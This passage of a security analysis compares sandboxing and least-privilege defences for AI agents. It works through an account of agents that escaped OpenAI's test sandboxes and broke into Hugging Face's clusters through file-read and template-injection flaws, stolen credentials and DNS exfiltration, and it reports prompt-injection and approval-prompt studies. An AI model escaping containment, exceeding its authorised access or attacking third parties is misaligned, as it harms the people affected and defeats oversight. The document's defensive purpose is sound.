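GitLab suggests an easier compromise: leave the mirror online but allow outgoing connections only to the registries it copies. It also recommends blocking every function needed only for administration and raising an alert when the mirror's traffic looks unusual. These measures would have prevented agents from using Artifactory to contact most websites. They go further than OpenAI's repairs of 5 and 6 July, which focused on the routes that agents were known to have abused.

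But they would not have closed every route. In July, the main message board was in the part of Artifactory that stored files from GitHub, where anyone with an account can publish. An agent with a leaked GitHub credential might therefore still be able to send data out through a permitted address. For agents that can find new flaws, a mirror with no outside connection is much safer.

A company could combine these methods by building the common packages into the image and keeping a larger selection in a read-only store, filling both from a disconnected mirror. Agents would never contact the mirror, so they could not attack it directly. This would suit a large testing programme better than a small team whose coding agent needs a different package every day.

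All three substitutes also make it more likely that an agent will lack something it needs, as happened in May, when missing files led agents to probe the mirror. An agent in a stricter sandbox therefore needs an approved way to report that a task is impossible, and its developers must not penalise it for then stopping. OpenAI says it is now training its models to recognise broken tasks and either ask for clarification or stop.

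## Hugging Face's production workers and what the intruding agents found there

Hugging Face's dataset workers are production machines that open files from strangers. In July 2026, the agents that had escaped OpenAI's sandboxes through its package mirror used these workers to enter Hugging Face's internal systems. Most of what they gained afterwards came from credentials and accounts with far more access than the workers needed.

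Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) gave a first account on 16 July, before either company knew whose agents were responsible. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) followed on 27 July with a detailed timeline.

### What the dataset workers do

Hugging Face hosts 1.5 million datasets, most of them uploaded by its users. Visitors to the website can preview the first rows of a dataset without downloading it. To prepare the preview, a worker has to open the uploaded files, convert them and return some of their contents. The worker cannot verify that the uploader is honest, and limiting previews to trusted people's files would make a public site much less useful.

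Datasets come in many formats, so an uploader can include a configuration file that specifies where the data is and how the worker should read it. The uploader therefore controls part of what the worker does, even if the dataset contains no program.

The workers run under Kubernetes, which manages containers across a group of machines called a cluster. Each machine is a node, and Kubernetes starts containers on it in small units called pods. The workers need a Python interpreter because the software that loads datasets is written in Python.

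### From reading files to running code

On 9 July, agents gained a base outside OpenAI by taking over a public service on the cloud platform Modal, where a customer ran CyberGym, a hacking test related to ExploitGym. The service compiled and ran C programs for anyone, without requiring a login. Its owner could not have removed the compiler, because the service's purpose was to compile strangers' code. But blocking outgoing connections would have made the service far less useful as a base.

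From there, agents used leaked Hugging Face user credentials to upload malicious datasets. *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, Hatagale's detailed account for the security-testing company SecureLayer7, describes an early attempt that failed. The dataset was configured to make a worker fetch data from an internal web address that gives out cloud credentials, but the loading software blocked the request because the address wasn't on its list of permitted addresses.

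On 11 July, the agents instead uploaded a dataset that pointed to a file on the worker itself. The dataset was in HDF5, a scientific data format that lets one file store its contents in another. The list of permitted addresses did not apply to local files, so at 4.38 a.m. UTC a worker read the file and returned its contents as if they were rows of data.

The agents had chosen to read the file in which Linux presents the worker's environment variables, which included credentials for Hugging Face's production systems. Within half an hour, agents had posted some of these credentials on their message board. They also read the worker's source code. They had not yet run any of their own code on Hugging Face's machines, although the company's first disclosure described both flaws in the loading software as ways to run code.

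The second flaw did let them run code. The loading software used Jinja2, a template system that evaluates expressions in text and replaces them with the results. Agents put an expression containing Python code in a field meant for a number, and the worker ran it. According to OpenAI, agents first executed a command this way at 4.07 p.m., eleven and a half hours after the first file theft.

### From one worker to other clusters

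The agents then extended their access in several steps, mostly on the same day:

1. They installed a Python script that fetched new commands from a public Hugging Face dataset every five seconds, ran them and uploaded the results. By the end, agents had run code on 41 workers.
2. They obtained credentials from the cloud metadata service. This is the internal address that the worker had earlier refused to contact for them. Any program on a cloud virtual machine can usually ask the service for temporary credentials that belong to the machine, without giving a password. The agents used these credentials to log in to Kubernetes as the node.
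3. They got a token for the account of a storage driver, the software that connects pods to disks. This account could create pods anywhere in the cluster, and no rule rejected pods that had full access to the machine underneath. By 7.53 p.m. agents had started such a pod and become administrators of a node. They went on to control eleven nodes.
4. They read a stored set of 136 keys. One key admitted new machines to Hugging Face's VPN, its private company network. Another belonged to a connector, part of the system through which staff reach the company's clusters. At 10.43 p.m. agents used the connector's credential to become administrators of other clusters.

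The worst mistake in the chain was how Hugging Face set up the connector. Several clusters shared the same connector credential, and the connector's account was in Kubernetes' group of unrestricted administrators, so the stolen credential gave unrestricted access to all of those clusters.

Over the next day and a half, agents joined the VPN, downloaded four private code repositories and got into the company's messaging system. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an independent study of the public evidence, found that the agents searched the company's Slack messages for information about their test.

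The published accounts disagree about how many clusters the agents controlled. OpenAI reports access equivalent to an administrator's on one connected cluster, and a pod with full access to its host on another. Hatagale counts two clusters on which agents became administrators within a second of each other. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by an Italian technology company, gives the number as "several". The connector listed about 54 destinations, but a cluster's presence on that list doesn't show that the agents controlled it.

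Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 of the agents' actions from logs the agents had left on the Modal service. The total includes two days of preparation before the first theft from a worker. The agents carried out 7,677 of these actions, or 44 per cent, on 11 July. The last came at 2.14 p.m. on 13 July, after Hugging Face's security team had cut off the agents' network access.

The agents had broad access but took little from customers. According to Hugging Face's summary, reproduced in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the only customer content they accessed was five datasets that seem to be connected with ExploitGym and CyberGym. They also read records of searches on the dataset server.

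### What each measure would have changed

The table shows the likely effect that each of five measures, on its own, would have had on what the agents did. "Stopped" means the agents would have needed another flaw or credential to continue. "Slowed" means they would have had to change their method or would have gained less. All entries are inferences from the published timelines, as neither company reports rerunning the attack with these measures in place.

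| Stage | No compilers, package managers or shells | No secrets in the environment | Metadata service blocked | Narrower accounts | No outgoing internet connections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading secrets from a worker | No effect | Stopped | No effect | Slowed | No effect |
| First code execution and remote control | Slowed | No effect | No effect | No effect | Slowed |
| Getting cloud credentials | No effect | Slowed | Stopped for the node's credentials | Slowed | No effect |
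| Control of a node | No effect | No effect | Probably stopped | Stopped | No effect |
| Spread to other clusters | No effect | No effect | Probably no effect | Stopped | Slowed |
| Taking data out | No effect | Slowed | No effect | Slowed | Slowed |

**Removing developer tools.** No published account mentions the use of a compiler or package manager in the attack on the workers. The shell mattered a little, because the agents' control script ran shell commands. Without a shell, the agents would have had to rewrite the script once to run Python code instead, and the later stages could then have gone ahead. Schneier asks how the incident differs from the Morris worm, which was also an experiment that escaped. For a defender, one difference is that the worm had no alternative when it could not find a compiler.

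A stripped-down worker image would have hindered the agents even less once they controlled the storage driver's account, because someone who can create pods can usually choose the container image those pods run, including one full of tools.

**Keeping secrets out of the environment** would have prevented the first theft, but only if Hugging Face had not moved them to another file that the worker could read, since the HDF5 flaw could expose any such file. Hatagale recommends workload identity, in which the platform recognises a program and issues it credentials when it needs them. This works well against an intruder who can only read files, but once the agents were running code inside the worker, they could have requested the same credentials.

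Hatagale observes that pods can often reach the metadata service because nobody has decided whether they should. Blocking it would have denied the agents the node's identity, which they used to get the storage driver's token. It probably would not have protected the other clusters. OpenAI says the agents read the connector's credential with a worker's own Kubernetes account, which did not depend on the metadata service. According to noze, Hugging Face blocked the service for all pods after the incident.

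Narrower account permissions would have limited the systems the agents could reach with the stolen credentials, though they would not have stopped the first theft. If the storage driver had been unable to create pods, the agents could not have used that route to the node. The intrusion would not have spread if the worker account had been unable to read the connector's credential, or if the connector's rights had covered only one cluster.

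**Blocking outgoing connections.** The first secrets left through the preview, which is how a worker normally returns data, so a firewall would not have flagged them. The control script also exchanged messages through Hugging Face's own datasets, which workers must be able to read. Swarm traces found that agents also hid data in DNS requests, the lookups that turn website names into network addresses, so a complete ban on internet connections has to cover those lookups too.

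The agents also downloaded a private 731 MB file to their base on Modal without sending it through a worker, so blocking the workers' connections would not have affected that download. They had stolen a key that Hugging Face used to sign access tokens, which let them make valid tokens and request the file as a user would.

A stricter firewall would have done better than the last column suggests. If it had let workers connect only to the few internal services they need, they could not have contacted the metadata service. They also could not have sent requests to Kubernetes' control interface, unless their normal work required it.

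None of the five measures would have prevented the first code execution. Preventing it required fixing the loading software, and Hugging Face closed both routes after the incident. It could also open each dataset in a sandbox that contains only that dataset and has no credentials or network access, much like the billing agent's chart-drawing worker. The flaws would then have given the agents little more than their own files. Other parts of the preview service would still need credentials to fetch datasets and store results, but they would not have to open untrusted files.

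### The case for restricting authority first

The agents found several flaws on their way to Hugging Face, but once inside they moved around mainly by logging in. noze points out that their main methods of moving between systems relied on identities: the node's credentials, tokens made with the stolen signing key and a GitHub account that could change code. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* likewise attributes most of the progress after the first code execution to exposed service credentials. Its remedies are least privilege, short-lived credentials and monitoring the accounts that machines use.

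One agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, used the template flaw to run code on a worker and obtained the node's temporary credentials. These had narrow permissions. The agent could look up the node and its pod, but Kubernetes denied its requests to list more of the cluster or read stored secrets. Other agents on similar workers found more powerful accounts and became administrators elsewhere.

The agents that went furthest ran on the more persistent research model, so this was not a controlled comparison. But Kubernetes' refusal did not depend on the model, so it would also have refused a more persistent agent until that agent found another credential.

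Hatagale reports similar results in Amazon's cloud. The agents sent every destructive request in a test mode, which checks whether an account has permission for an action without carrying it out, and the cloud's permission system denied every real change they attempted. The agents were apparently mapping what they could reach and making little attempt to cause damage, so the test-mode requests are weak evidence of how well the permissions would have stopped an intruder trying to destroy things.

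Restricted accounts also protect a system when nobody knows how an intruder will get in. Renaming the compiler gave this kind of protection in 1988, but only against a worm that followed a fixed script. A connector with rights on only one cluster would have limited the agents whether they had entered through HDF5, Jinja2 or an undiscovered flaw.

A worker that converts tables needs Python, but it has no use for a VPN key or administrator rights on another cluster, so removing those would not interrupt its work.

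Hugging Face offers previews of private datasets to paying customers, so something in the preview service must still be able to read private data. The company could issue a separate token for each job, valid for a few minutes and for one dataset. An attacker who uploaded a malicious dataset could then steal little beyond that dataset's own contents. This is practical for a preview worker because its task is known before it starts.

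The 136 keys would need a different remedy. Tailscale, which makes the VPN software that Hugging Face used, reports that one was a reusable key for adding automated test machines. Agents used it to add 181 machines to the network without exploiting any flaw in the software. Tailscale says many security teams treated large stores of long-lived keys as a low priority before attackers worked at machine speed.

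It suggests two replacements. In the first, a vault stores the permanent credentials and gives programs only short-lived ones. In the second, programs send their requests through a proxy, which adds the credential and passes the request on, so the programs never hold the credential. Tailscale sells such a proxy and says that, fully deployed, it would have prevented the agents from reading the keys.

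That may well be true of the keys themselves, but an intruder who controls a worker can still send requests through the worker's proxy. The proxy still helps, because the intruder can make only the requests it allows for that worker and cannot copy the credential elsewhere to keep using it after losing the worker.

Narrow permissions take continual work and depend on software that can have flaws, as Artifactory did at OpenAI. A company that restricts permissions first still has to install security updates and isolate the software that opens untrusted files.

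### Delay and alarms

Supporters of removing developer tools can reply that even simple obstacles add up. Each time an agent tries to run a missing program, it wastes an attempt and produces an error that the defender can record. The defender needs to notice only one of these errors before the agent gets past all the obstacles.

The agents at Hugging Face left many traces of their activity. Elastic, which makes security-monitoring software, lists signs that Hugging Face's responders noticed, including commands repeated after they had worked and skilled attacks followed by malformed commands. The agents also left encryption keys behind.

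The argument that removing tools delays attackers is weak when the attackers work this fast. On 11 July the agents averaged about 320 recorded actions an hour. If removing a dozen tools had forced them to make 50 extra attempts per tool, the 600 attempts would have taken less than two hours at that rate. Willison quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders". One reason the company gave was that agents can quickly replace a path that fails.

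When the list of permitted addresses blocked the metadata service, the agents turned to local files. They sent messages through more than a hundred single-use web addresses, so closing one did little to stop them. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* describes them changing routes and rebuilding their access whenever defenders closed a path.

The agents took eleven and a half hours to get from reading a worker's files to running code on it because they had to find and test another flaw, whereas getting around a missing shell only requires rewriting a command. A defender who wants to delay an agent should choose barriers that it can't get past without a new flaw or a new credential. Most of those barriers are limits on accounts and networks.

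The argument about alarms is stronger. Elastic recommends watching for workers that start shells or download programs, since converting a dataset should rarely require either. On a worker without a shell, even a failed attempt to start one can raise an alarm, and few of those alarms should be false.

Hugging Face already had alarms, though. According to its first disclosure, an AI system discovered the intrusion by connecting several warning signs. Accounts of the later timeline are less favourable and differ slightly. According to noze, several security tools produced signals, but nothing combined them while the attack was under way. Hatagale writes that the system did combine them but gave the result too low a priority to page the staff on call. In both accounts, the tools detected something but people responded late.

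More alarms of the same kind might have made this worse. Investigators had to make sense of thousands of actions. Most led nowhere, and Hatagale counts only 56 that took data out. The agents had also compressed and scrambled many of their messages. A simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators eventually identified.

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked much of the work because it contained real attack code. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines and did in hours what would normally take days. But the analysis mainly helped reconstruct the attack after most of the damage was done.

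An alarm therefore has to be rare enough to take seriously and important enough to wake someone. Hugging Face says its serious alerts now page a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The attack was busiest on a Saturday. If the first command on a worker, at 4.07 that afternoon, had paged someone, they would have had more than six hours to shut the workers down before the agents became administrators of other clusters.

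## Coding agents that get every tool inside a sandbox

A coding agent routinely compiles programs, runs tests and installs packages, so a company that removes those tools gives up most of what it wanted the agent for. The company can instead keep every tool and run the agent in a sandbox, an environment with limits on what it can reach. Anthropic offers this in its coding agent, Claude Code. *Agenten-Sandbox* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex, GitHub's Copilot and the code editor Cursor now have built-in sandboxes too.

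### The case for keeping the tools

An attacker who tricks a coding agent can do most of what they want with Python alone. Removing gcc therefore mainly burdens the legitimate user, because the agent can no longer build the company's C code.

Sandbox rules apply to every tool the agent uses. A rule that blocks access to the folder of login keys applies to a standard Linux command, a Python script and a program the agent has just compiled. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a sandbox that can inspect the name and arguments of each program before it starts, but treats this only as a warning signal because hostile code "can rename or reimplement the tool".

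An agent with the tools it needs also has less reason to look for workarounds. Anthropic describes a case where Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automatic check blocked the attempt. OpenAI's agents first probed their package mirror because files were missing. Neither case involved a missing compiler, but an agent that cannot build its project might similarly look for another machine that can.

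Anthropic's engineers are mainly concerned with how much damage an accident could do. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access was now routine. Better training makes a failure less likely, but each new permission increases the damage that the worst failure could do. A sandbox limits that damage regardless of how the model behaves.

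### How often people approve what an agent asks

Before sandboxes, the usual safeguard was to ask the user. Claude Code originally read files freely but asked before writing a file, running a shell command or using the network. By May 2026, users were approving about 93 per cent of the permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97 per cent in August.

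A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the commands are harmless. Anthropic therefore had a research firm hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, the firm replaced one prompt with a request to run an obviously dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

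The study also tested auto mode, in which a second model reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The testers caught only six that it missed, so combining the two would have stopped 943. Anthropic published these results while announcing auto mode as the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, but the gap between their results and auto mode's is too wide for that to explain all of it.

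Many users had already switched off much of the protection. Almost half of those who ran Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. A common rule approves every command that starts with "python", which in practice approves any action. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off entirely.

Turning on Claude Code's sandbox reduced the number of approval prompts by 84 per cent, according to Anthropic, so someone who would have seen 50 sees eight. The testers were most alert during the first few prompts of a session, but even then they approved about five out of six dangerous commands. Most of the sandbox's benefit must therefore come from its limits on the commands that no longer need approval.

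Approval also fails when the user has been deceived. In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher testing the company's defences persuaded an employee by email to paste a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine set-up work but included an instruction to send cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network traffic could reliably have prevented this, because the instruction came from the user and the model had nothing unusual to detect.

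### What each layer stops

Most sandboxes for agents combine several older techniques. The simplest is a separate user account. Linux checks which account a program runs under before letting it open a file, so an agent with its own ordinary account cannot change system programs or read the developer's private files. However, an agent that a developer starts on a laptop normally runs under the developer's account and can read whatever the developer can. A separate account does little to control network traffic.

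The kernel uses namespaces to give a group of processes its own view of the files, the running programs and the network. A program cannot open a file that is missing from its view, and a program in an empty network namespace cannot contact any other machine until someone adds a route. Docker uses namespaces to separate containers. Claude Code's sandbox on Linux uses bubblewrap, a small tool that creates namespaces without administrator rights.

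Containers still share the host's kernel, and a flaw in how the kernel handles one system call may let a program take over the whole machine. A seccomp filter blocks system calls that the program should not need, which prevents it from exploiting some of those flaws. Docker's default filter blocks about 44 calls, according to Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*, and a team can write a stricter one. Because the filter cannot read file names, it can stop a program from opening all files but cannot make an exception for one folder.

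Landlock, another Linux feature, supplies the file rules. Before running anything risky, a program uses Landlock to give up access to all but a few folders and network ports, which requires no administrator rights. Help Net Security's *Nono* (2026), an article about a sandbox built on Landlock, notes that the limits last for the life of the process. Programs that the process starts inherit them. Landlock can keep an agent away from login keys, but it offers little protection against a flaw in the kernel, because the kernel enforces it.

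gVisor, which Google developed, places another program between the container and the kernel. It receives the container's system calls and handles most of them itself. Malicious code would first have to exploit gVisor, and would then have access to only a small part of the real kernel. Calculations run at nearly full speed, but simple system calls take about twice as long, and work that constantly opens and closes files can be 10 to 200 times slower. Installing packages and compiling code involve a lot of that work, so gVisor can slow a coding agent much more than an agent that mostly calculates.

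An attacker who exploits the kernel inside a microVM controls only that virtual machine. To reach the host, the attacker also needs a flaw in the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. OpenAI began requiring microVMs after its agents used a kernel flaw to escape from a container. Anthropic warns that a virtual machine is not automatically safer than gVisor, because hypervisors have flaws too.

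Firecracker, a widely used system, can start a microVM in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory. Pillar Security, which compared 14 sandbox products for coding agents, gives start-up times of about 90 milliseconds for Daytona's containers and 150 for E2B's microVMs. That difference is no reason to choose containers, which provide a weaker boundary, for a task that lasts several minutes.

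An egress proxy, rather than any of these layers, controls which websites an agent may contact. This server sits outside the sandbox, receives all outgoing requests, and blocks any to addresses that are not on a list of permitted sites. In a strict set-up, the sandbox has no network connection except a channel to this proxy, so malware that tries to bypass the proxy cannot connect to anything.

The list limits where data can go, but not what the agent can do at a permitted site. Anthropic explains that Claude Code's built-in proxy checks the name of the requested site without decrypting the traffic, so it cannot distinguish a harmless download from an upload of stolen files. After a flaw of this kind in another product, Anthropic began to treat each permitted site as a "capability grant", meaning permission to use every function the site offers.

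A credential proxy, which Tailscale suggests as a replacement for long-lived keys, adds a password or key to a request after it leaves the sandbox. Most requests are encrypted before they reach the proxy, so it has to decrypt each one, add the key and re-encrypt the request. The sandbox must therefore be configured to trust the proxy's certificate. Alternatively, the agent can request a narrow action, such as "fetch this repository", which a program outside the sandbox carries out with the key.

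Bisi (2026), in *Docker Sandboxes Kits*, ran a coding agent called Command Code in a microVM with its approval prompts turned off. A credential proxy on the host added the agent's API key.

### How Anthropic combines the layers

Anthropic uses a different boundary in each of three products.

| Product | Where the agent's code runs | Main boundary | What the code can damage if the boundary holds |
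|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | Anthropic's servers | A gVisor container | Temporary files from one session |
| Claude Code, with its sandbox on | The user's computer | Seatbelt on macOS, bubblewrap on Linux | The project folder |
| Claude Cowork | A virtual machine on the user's computer | A hypervisor | The folders the user has shared |

Anthropic chose these boundaries partly based on how well users can supervise the agent. Most Claude Code users are programmers who can read a shell command. Claude Cowork does general office work, and its users often can't judge whether a command is safe, so Anthropic gave it a stronger boundary that is always on.

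Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. Once a user turns it on, shell commands can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes a proxy outside the sandbox that prompts the user for permission to reach new websites. Commands can still read most other files on the computer, including login keys, unless someone adds rules against it. The default settings therefore rely on the network limits to prevent a command from stealing a key.

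The sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude's own file-editing tools follow separate permission rules. Local MCP servers, which give an agent extra tools, run outside the sandbox with the user's full access. The poisoned LiteLLM library reached an engineer's laptop through an MCP server in Cursor, and a sandbox with this design would not have contained it. Anthropic recommends running the whole agent in a container or virtual machine for users who want one boundary around everything.

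Some defaults favour convenience. If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox. If a sandboxed command fails, Claude can ask to rerun it outside the sandbox, and an earlier rule approving that command also approves the rerun. This brings back the approval problem at a bad moment, because the user wants the failed command to work. A company can turn off both behaviours and prevent its programmers from turning them back on.

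Willison, a programmer who also writes about AI, has built other tools to close these gaps. The tools in *External sandboxes for coding agents* (Willison, 2026) run every command from Claude Code, Codex or an agent called Pi in a separate Linux sandbox, which can access only the folders and websites that the user allows. They are prototypes, but they show that users don't have to rely on the agent maker's sandbox.

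Claude Cowork originally ran the whole agent inside its virtual machine. If the virtual machine failed to start, the product stopped working, so Anthropic moved the part that communicates with the model outside and left code execution inside. The billing agent's chart-drawing worker is split the same way. Cowork's credentials stay in the host computer's password store, and the virtual machine gets a limited token for each session, which Anthropic can cancel separately.

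Isolation also has drawbacks. Companies found that their security software could not monitor activity inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators collect logs afterwards, but that is not live monitoring, and the intrusion at Hugging Face showed how harmful a late response can be. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* also calls sandboxing "high-maintenance", because someone has to change the settings for each new capability.

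### A "pip install" inside a sandbox

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to draw charts, and the agent decides to install a Python package. It works in a microVM as an ordinary user. File rules limit it to the project folder and the system's programs, and it can reach the network only through an egress proxy and a credential proxy. The installation goes like this:

1. The model requests the command "pip install" with the package's name. The software outside the microVM starts the command inside it, without asking the developer.
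2. pip, Python's package manager, runs under the agent's ordinary account. It cannot change the system's copy of Python, so it installs the package in the project folder.
3. pip follows the proxy settings and sends its request to the egress proxy, which finds PyPI on its list and connects. If the company has its own package mirror, the credential proxy adds the password.
4. pip downloads the package. If it contains C source code, pip runs the package's build script, which starts the compiler. Without a compiler the installation would fail at this point.
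5. The agent runs its chart program, which loads the package.
6. The software outside deletes the microVM and keeps the project folder.

From the fourth step on, third-party code may be running, such as npm install scripts. Each layer limits a different thing that a malicious package might try.

| What the package tries | What acts against it |
|---|---|
| Replace a system program | The ordinary user account |
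| Read the developer's login keys | The microVM, which contains only the shared project folder |
| Read passwords from environment variables | The credential proxy, which keeps them outside |
| Take over the machine through a kernel flaw | The seccomp filter, if it blocks the call; otherwise the microVM confines the damage |
| Send the project's code to an unknown server | The egress proxy |
| Send the code to a permitted site | Nothing, unless the proxy also inspects the contents |
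| Change the project's own files | Nothing, because the agent needs to change them |

The microVM makes some of the other layers less important. Even without file rules, the package could not read keys on the developer's computer, because the microVM has no access to them. But many programmers keep passwords in the project folder, in a file called ".env". Anthropic recommends removing such files before sharing a folder with an agent, even with read-only access.

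Settings that are too strict would stop the installation. In a sample container from Anthropic's documentation, the code is read-only and programs cannot run from temporary folders. This suits an agent that reviews code, but a coding agent could not install the charting package in the project folder. If it used a temporary folder instead, Linux would not load any compiled parts.

This sandbox would probably have blocked most of the damage in the LiteLLM attack, because the malware sent the credentials it collected to an address that no reasonable list of permitted sites would include. The sandbox's effect on the Nx malware is harder to judge because that malware sent stolen data to GitHub, which coding agents often need to reach. Keeping the user's GitHub token and other secrets out of the sandbox would have helped more than the list.

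### Sandlock

Sandlock is Wang and Zheng's attempt to make a sandbox light enough to use for every command. Coding agents may run dozens of short commands a minute, and Wang and Zheng argue that containers and virtual machines start too slowly for that. Sandlock runs on Linux 6.12 or later without administrator rights or a container image.

If a rule can be decided before a command starts, such as which folders the command may read, Sandlock gives it to Landlock or seccomp and the kernel enforces it. If the decision depends on what the program does, the kernel pauses the program and passes the request to a supervisor process outside the sandbox. When a program tries to connect to a website, for example, the supervisor copies the address, checks it and makes the connection itself from that copy, so the program cannot switch to another address after the check. Sandlock refuses any request it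 cannot check safely.

The supervisor can change the rules while a task is under way. For example, it can allow network access during an installation and cut it off when the tests begin, since tests often don't need it. Sandlock can also save a command's file changes separately and let the developer keep or discard them. A developer can split a task between two sandboxes, one that reads private data but has no network access and one that uses the network but cannot read the data.

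Wang and Zheng measured start-up times on an ordinary Linux computer. Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a simple command, for a total of about 6, and Docker took about 44 times as long. For 60 commands, the total is less than half a second with Sandlock and about 16 seconds with Docker. This comparison assumes a new container for each command. A team that keeps one container open for the whole session waits for Docker to start only once.

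| Test with the Redis database | No sandbox | Sandlock | Docker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write requests per second | 75,500 | 75,200 | About 76% of the speed without a sandbox |
| Read requests per second | 73,900 | 74,200 | About 76% of the speed without a sandbox |
| Time within which 99% of requests finished | 0.49 ms | 0.51 ms | Roughly three times as long |

Network rules for particular websites add more delay, because the supervisor has to handle each message. They raised the time for a small message and its reply from 20 to 55 microseconds. The difference is negligible for an agent, since a single request to a language model takes at least a tenth of a second.

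Sandlock also passed ten checks of its rules, such as blocking access to a forbidden file and stopping a program that asked for too much memory. These checks show that it enforces its settings in simple cases, but they don't test it against a determined attacker. Wang and Zheng say Sandlock isn't meant to stop attacks that exploit kernel flaws, and they recommend a microVM for running hostile code from many customers. A microVM also seems sensible for very capable agents, given OpenAI's experience with agents that exploit kernel flaws.

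### Codex, Cloudflare and other sandboxes

OpenAI's Codex, like Claude Code, uses Apple's Seatbelt to restrict commands on macOS. It also has a Full Access mode and an Auto-review mode, in which a model checks the agent's actions. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs tested both modes for Anthropic, running each of 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 19 per cent of runs with Full Access and 5.8 per cent with Auto-review. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode.

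The ranking of the two companies deserves some caution because Anthropic paid for this test, the attackers had developed their methods against an older Claude model, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review before the results appeared. In the Codex tests, a reviewing model stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but about 42 out of 720 still got through. A company would want a sandbox to limit what such attacks could do.

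Cloudflare, a company that runs websites and programs for its customers, rents out sandboxes that already contain Python, Node.js and common developer tools. Cloudflare tells users to install anything else with pip, npm or Debian's apt. Each sandbox is a separate container. Programs within a sandbox can see the same files, so Cloudflare recommends giving each user who runs untrusted code their own sandbox.

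The sandboxes in Cloudflare's documentation examples can download packages and contact outside websites without extra set-up, which is convenient for an agent that works on public material. If a sandbox held customers' records or a valuable key, malware could send them anywhere, so the developer would need to restrict outgoing traffic and keep the key elsewhere.

The security company Kudelski Security published a comparison of four other products in November, *Sandboxing AI Coding Agents* (Amiet, 2026). It covers nono, Docker Sandboxes, Microsandbox and OpenShell, which have different boundaries:

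- nono applies Landlock to the agent's process. A newer feature gives each tool its own narrower permissions, so that a tool doesn't inherit everything the agent can do.
- Docker Sandboxes put each agent in a microVM. Sekaran and Selajev, in *Docker Sandboxes vs. Containers*, explain that each microVM also has a private copy of Docker's engine, so the agent can build containers without controlling the host's.
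- Microsandbox also uses microVMs.
- OpenShell, from the chip company NVIDIA, has detailed network rules. An example in *Agent Sandbox Comparison Matrix* (2026) lets one download program read from GitHub's programming interface but not send changes to it. Administrators can update these rules while the agent is running, but the file rules are fixed when the sandbox starts.

Network rules and kernel isolation protect against different attacks. Geiger (2026), in *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes*, writes that OpenShell can catch data theft but cannot stop kernel exploits. Red Hat's containers, which run in virtual machines, can stop kernel exploits but cannot catch data theft. Geiger writes for Red Hat, which sells those containers and benefits from Geiger's advice to use both. The advice is still sound, because stealing data through an open connection does not require a kernel flaw.

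Other comparisons have found no clear winner. TNG Technology Consulting's *AI Insight #5* (September 2026) reports a test of four sandboxes (nono, Claude Code's and two of TNG's own) against six kinds of attack. None blocked all six, but each was better than no sandbox. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), a security study, ranks products separately on each measure and gives no overall ranking. The best choice is therefore different for a company that mainly fears stolen data than for one that runs strangers' code on shared machines.

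Whichever product it chooses, a company should rely on established parts. Anthropic reports that its hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp held up, and that the weak part was a network proxy it had written itself. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) tested four general-purpose agents, but no coding agents. They similarly found that well-known operating system techniques could reduce many of the agents' flaws, although some abilities would remain insecure.

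### Developer tools outside the sandbox

Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) found in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* that trusted programs outside a sandbox may act on files the agent wrote inside it. Egress filters can also have flaws that let data out. The first weakness affected Cursor, Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*, three vendors had issued fixes, while Google had given its two reports a lower severity.

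Whoever sets the sandbox's boundary has to consider every program that later uses the project folder. On a programmer's laptop, these include the code editor and its extensions, the version control program, and the tools that build and test the project. Many start automatically when a folder opens or a file changes, so the programmer may not know they have run.

A programmer can move most of these tools inside the sandbox. The editor's window stays on the laptop, while its extensions and the build and test programs run in the same virtual machine as the agent. If a file from the agent causes one of them to do something harmful, the damage stays inside the virtual machine. The programmer can also give the agent a copy of the project and transfer its changes only after a review. An experienced programmer can check a small change, but the evidence on approval prompts suggests that people will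 not read a hundred such changes carefully.

Removing tools is much more useful on a server that only hosts sandboxes. Nobody needs to compile or install project packages outside the sandboxes, so administrators can remove the compilers, package managers and most language tools from the host. The agents keep all their tools, and fewer programs remain outside the sandboxes that could act on the agents' files. An alarm for running compilers, which coding agents had made useless, also works again if it covers only the host, because any compiler running there is now suspicious.

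The host still needs the two proxies and the software that creates sandboxes. These programs should treat everything from a sandbox as untrusted, including file names and logs. Administrators can update the host by replacing its whole system image, as teams do with containers, so it doesn't need a compiler for repairs.

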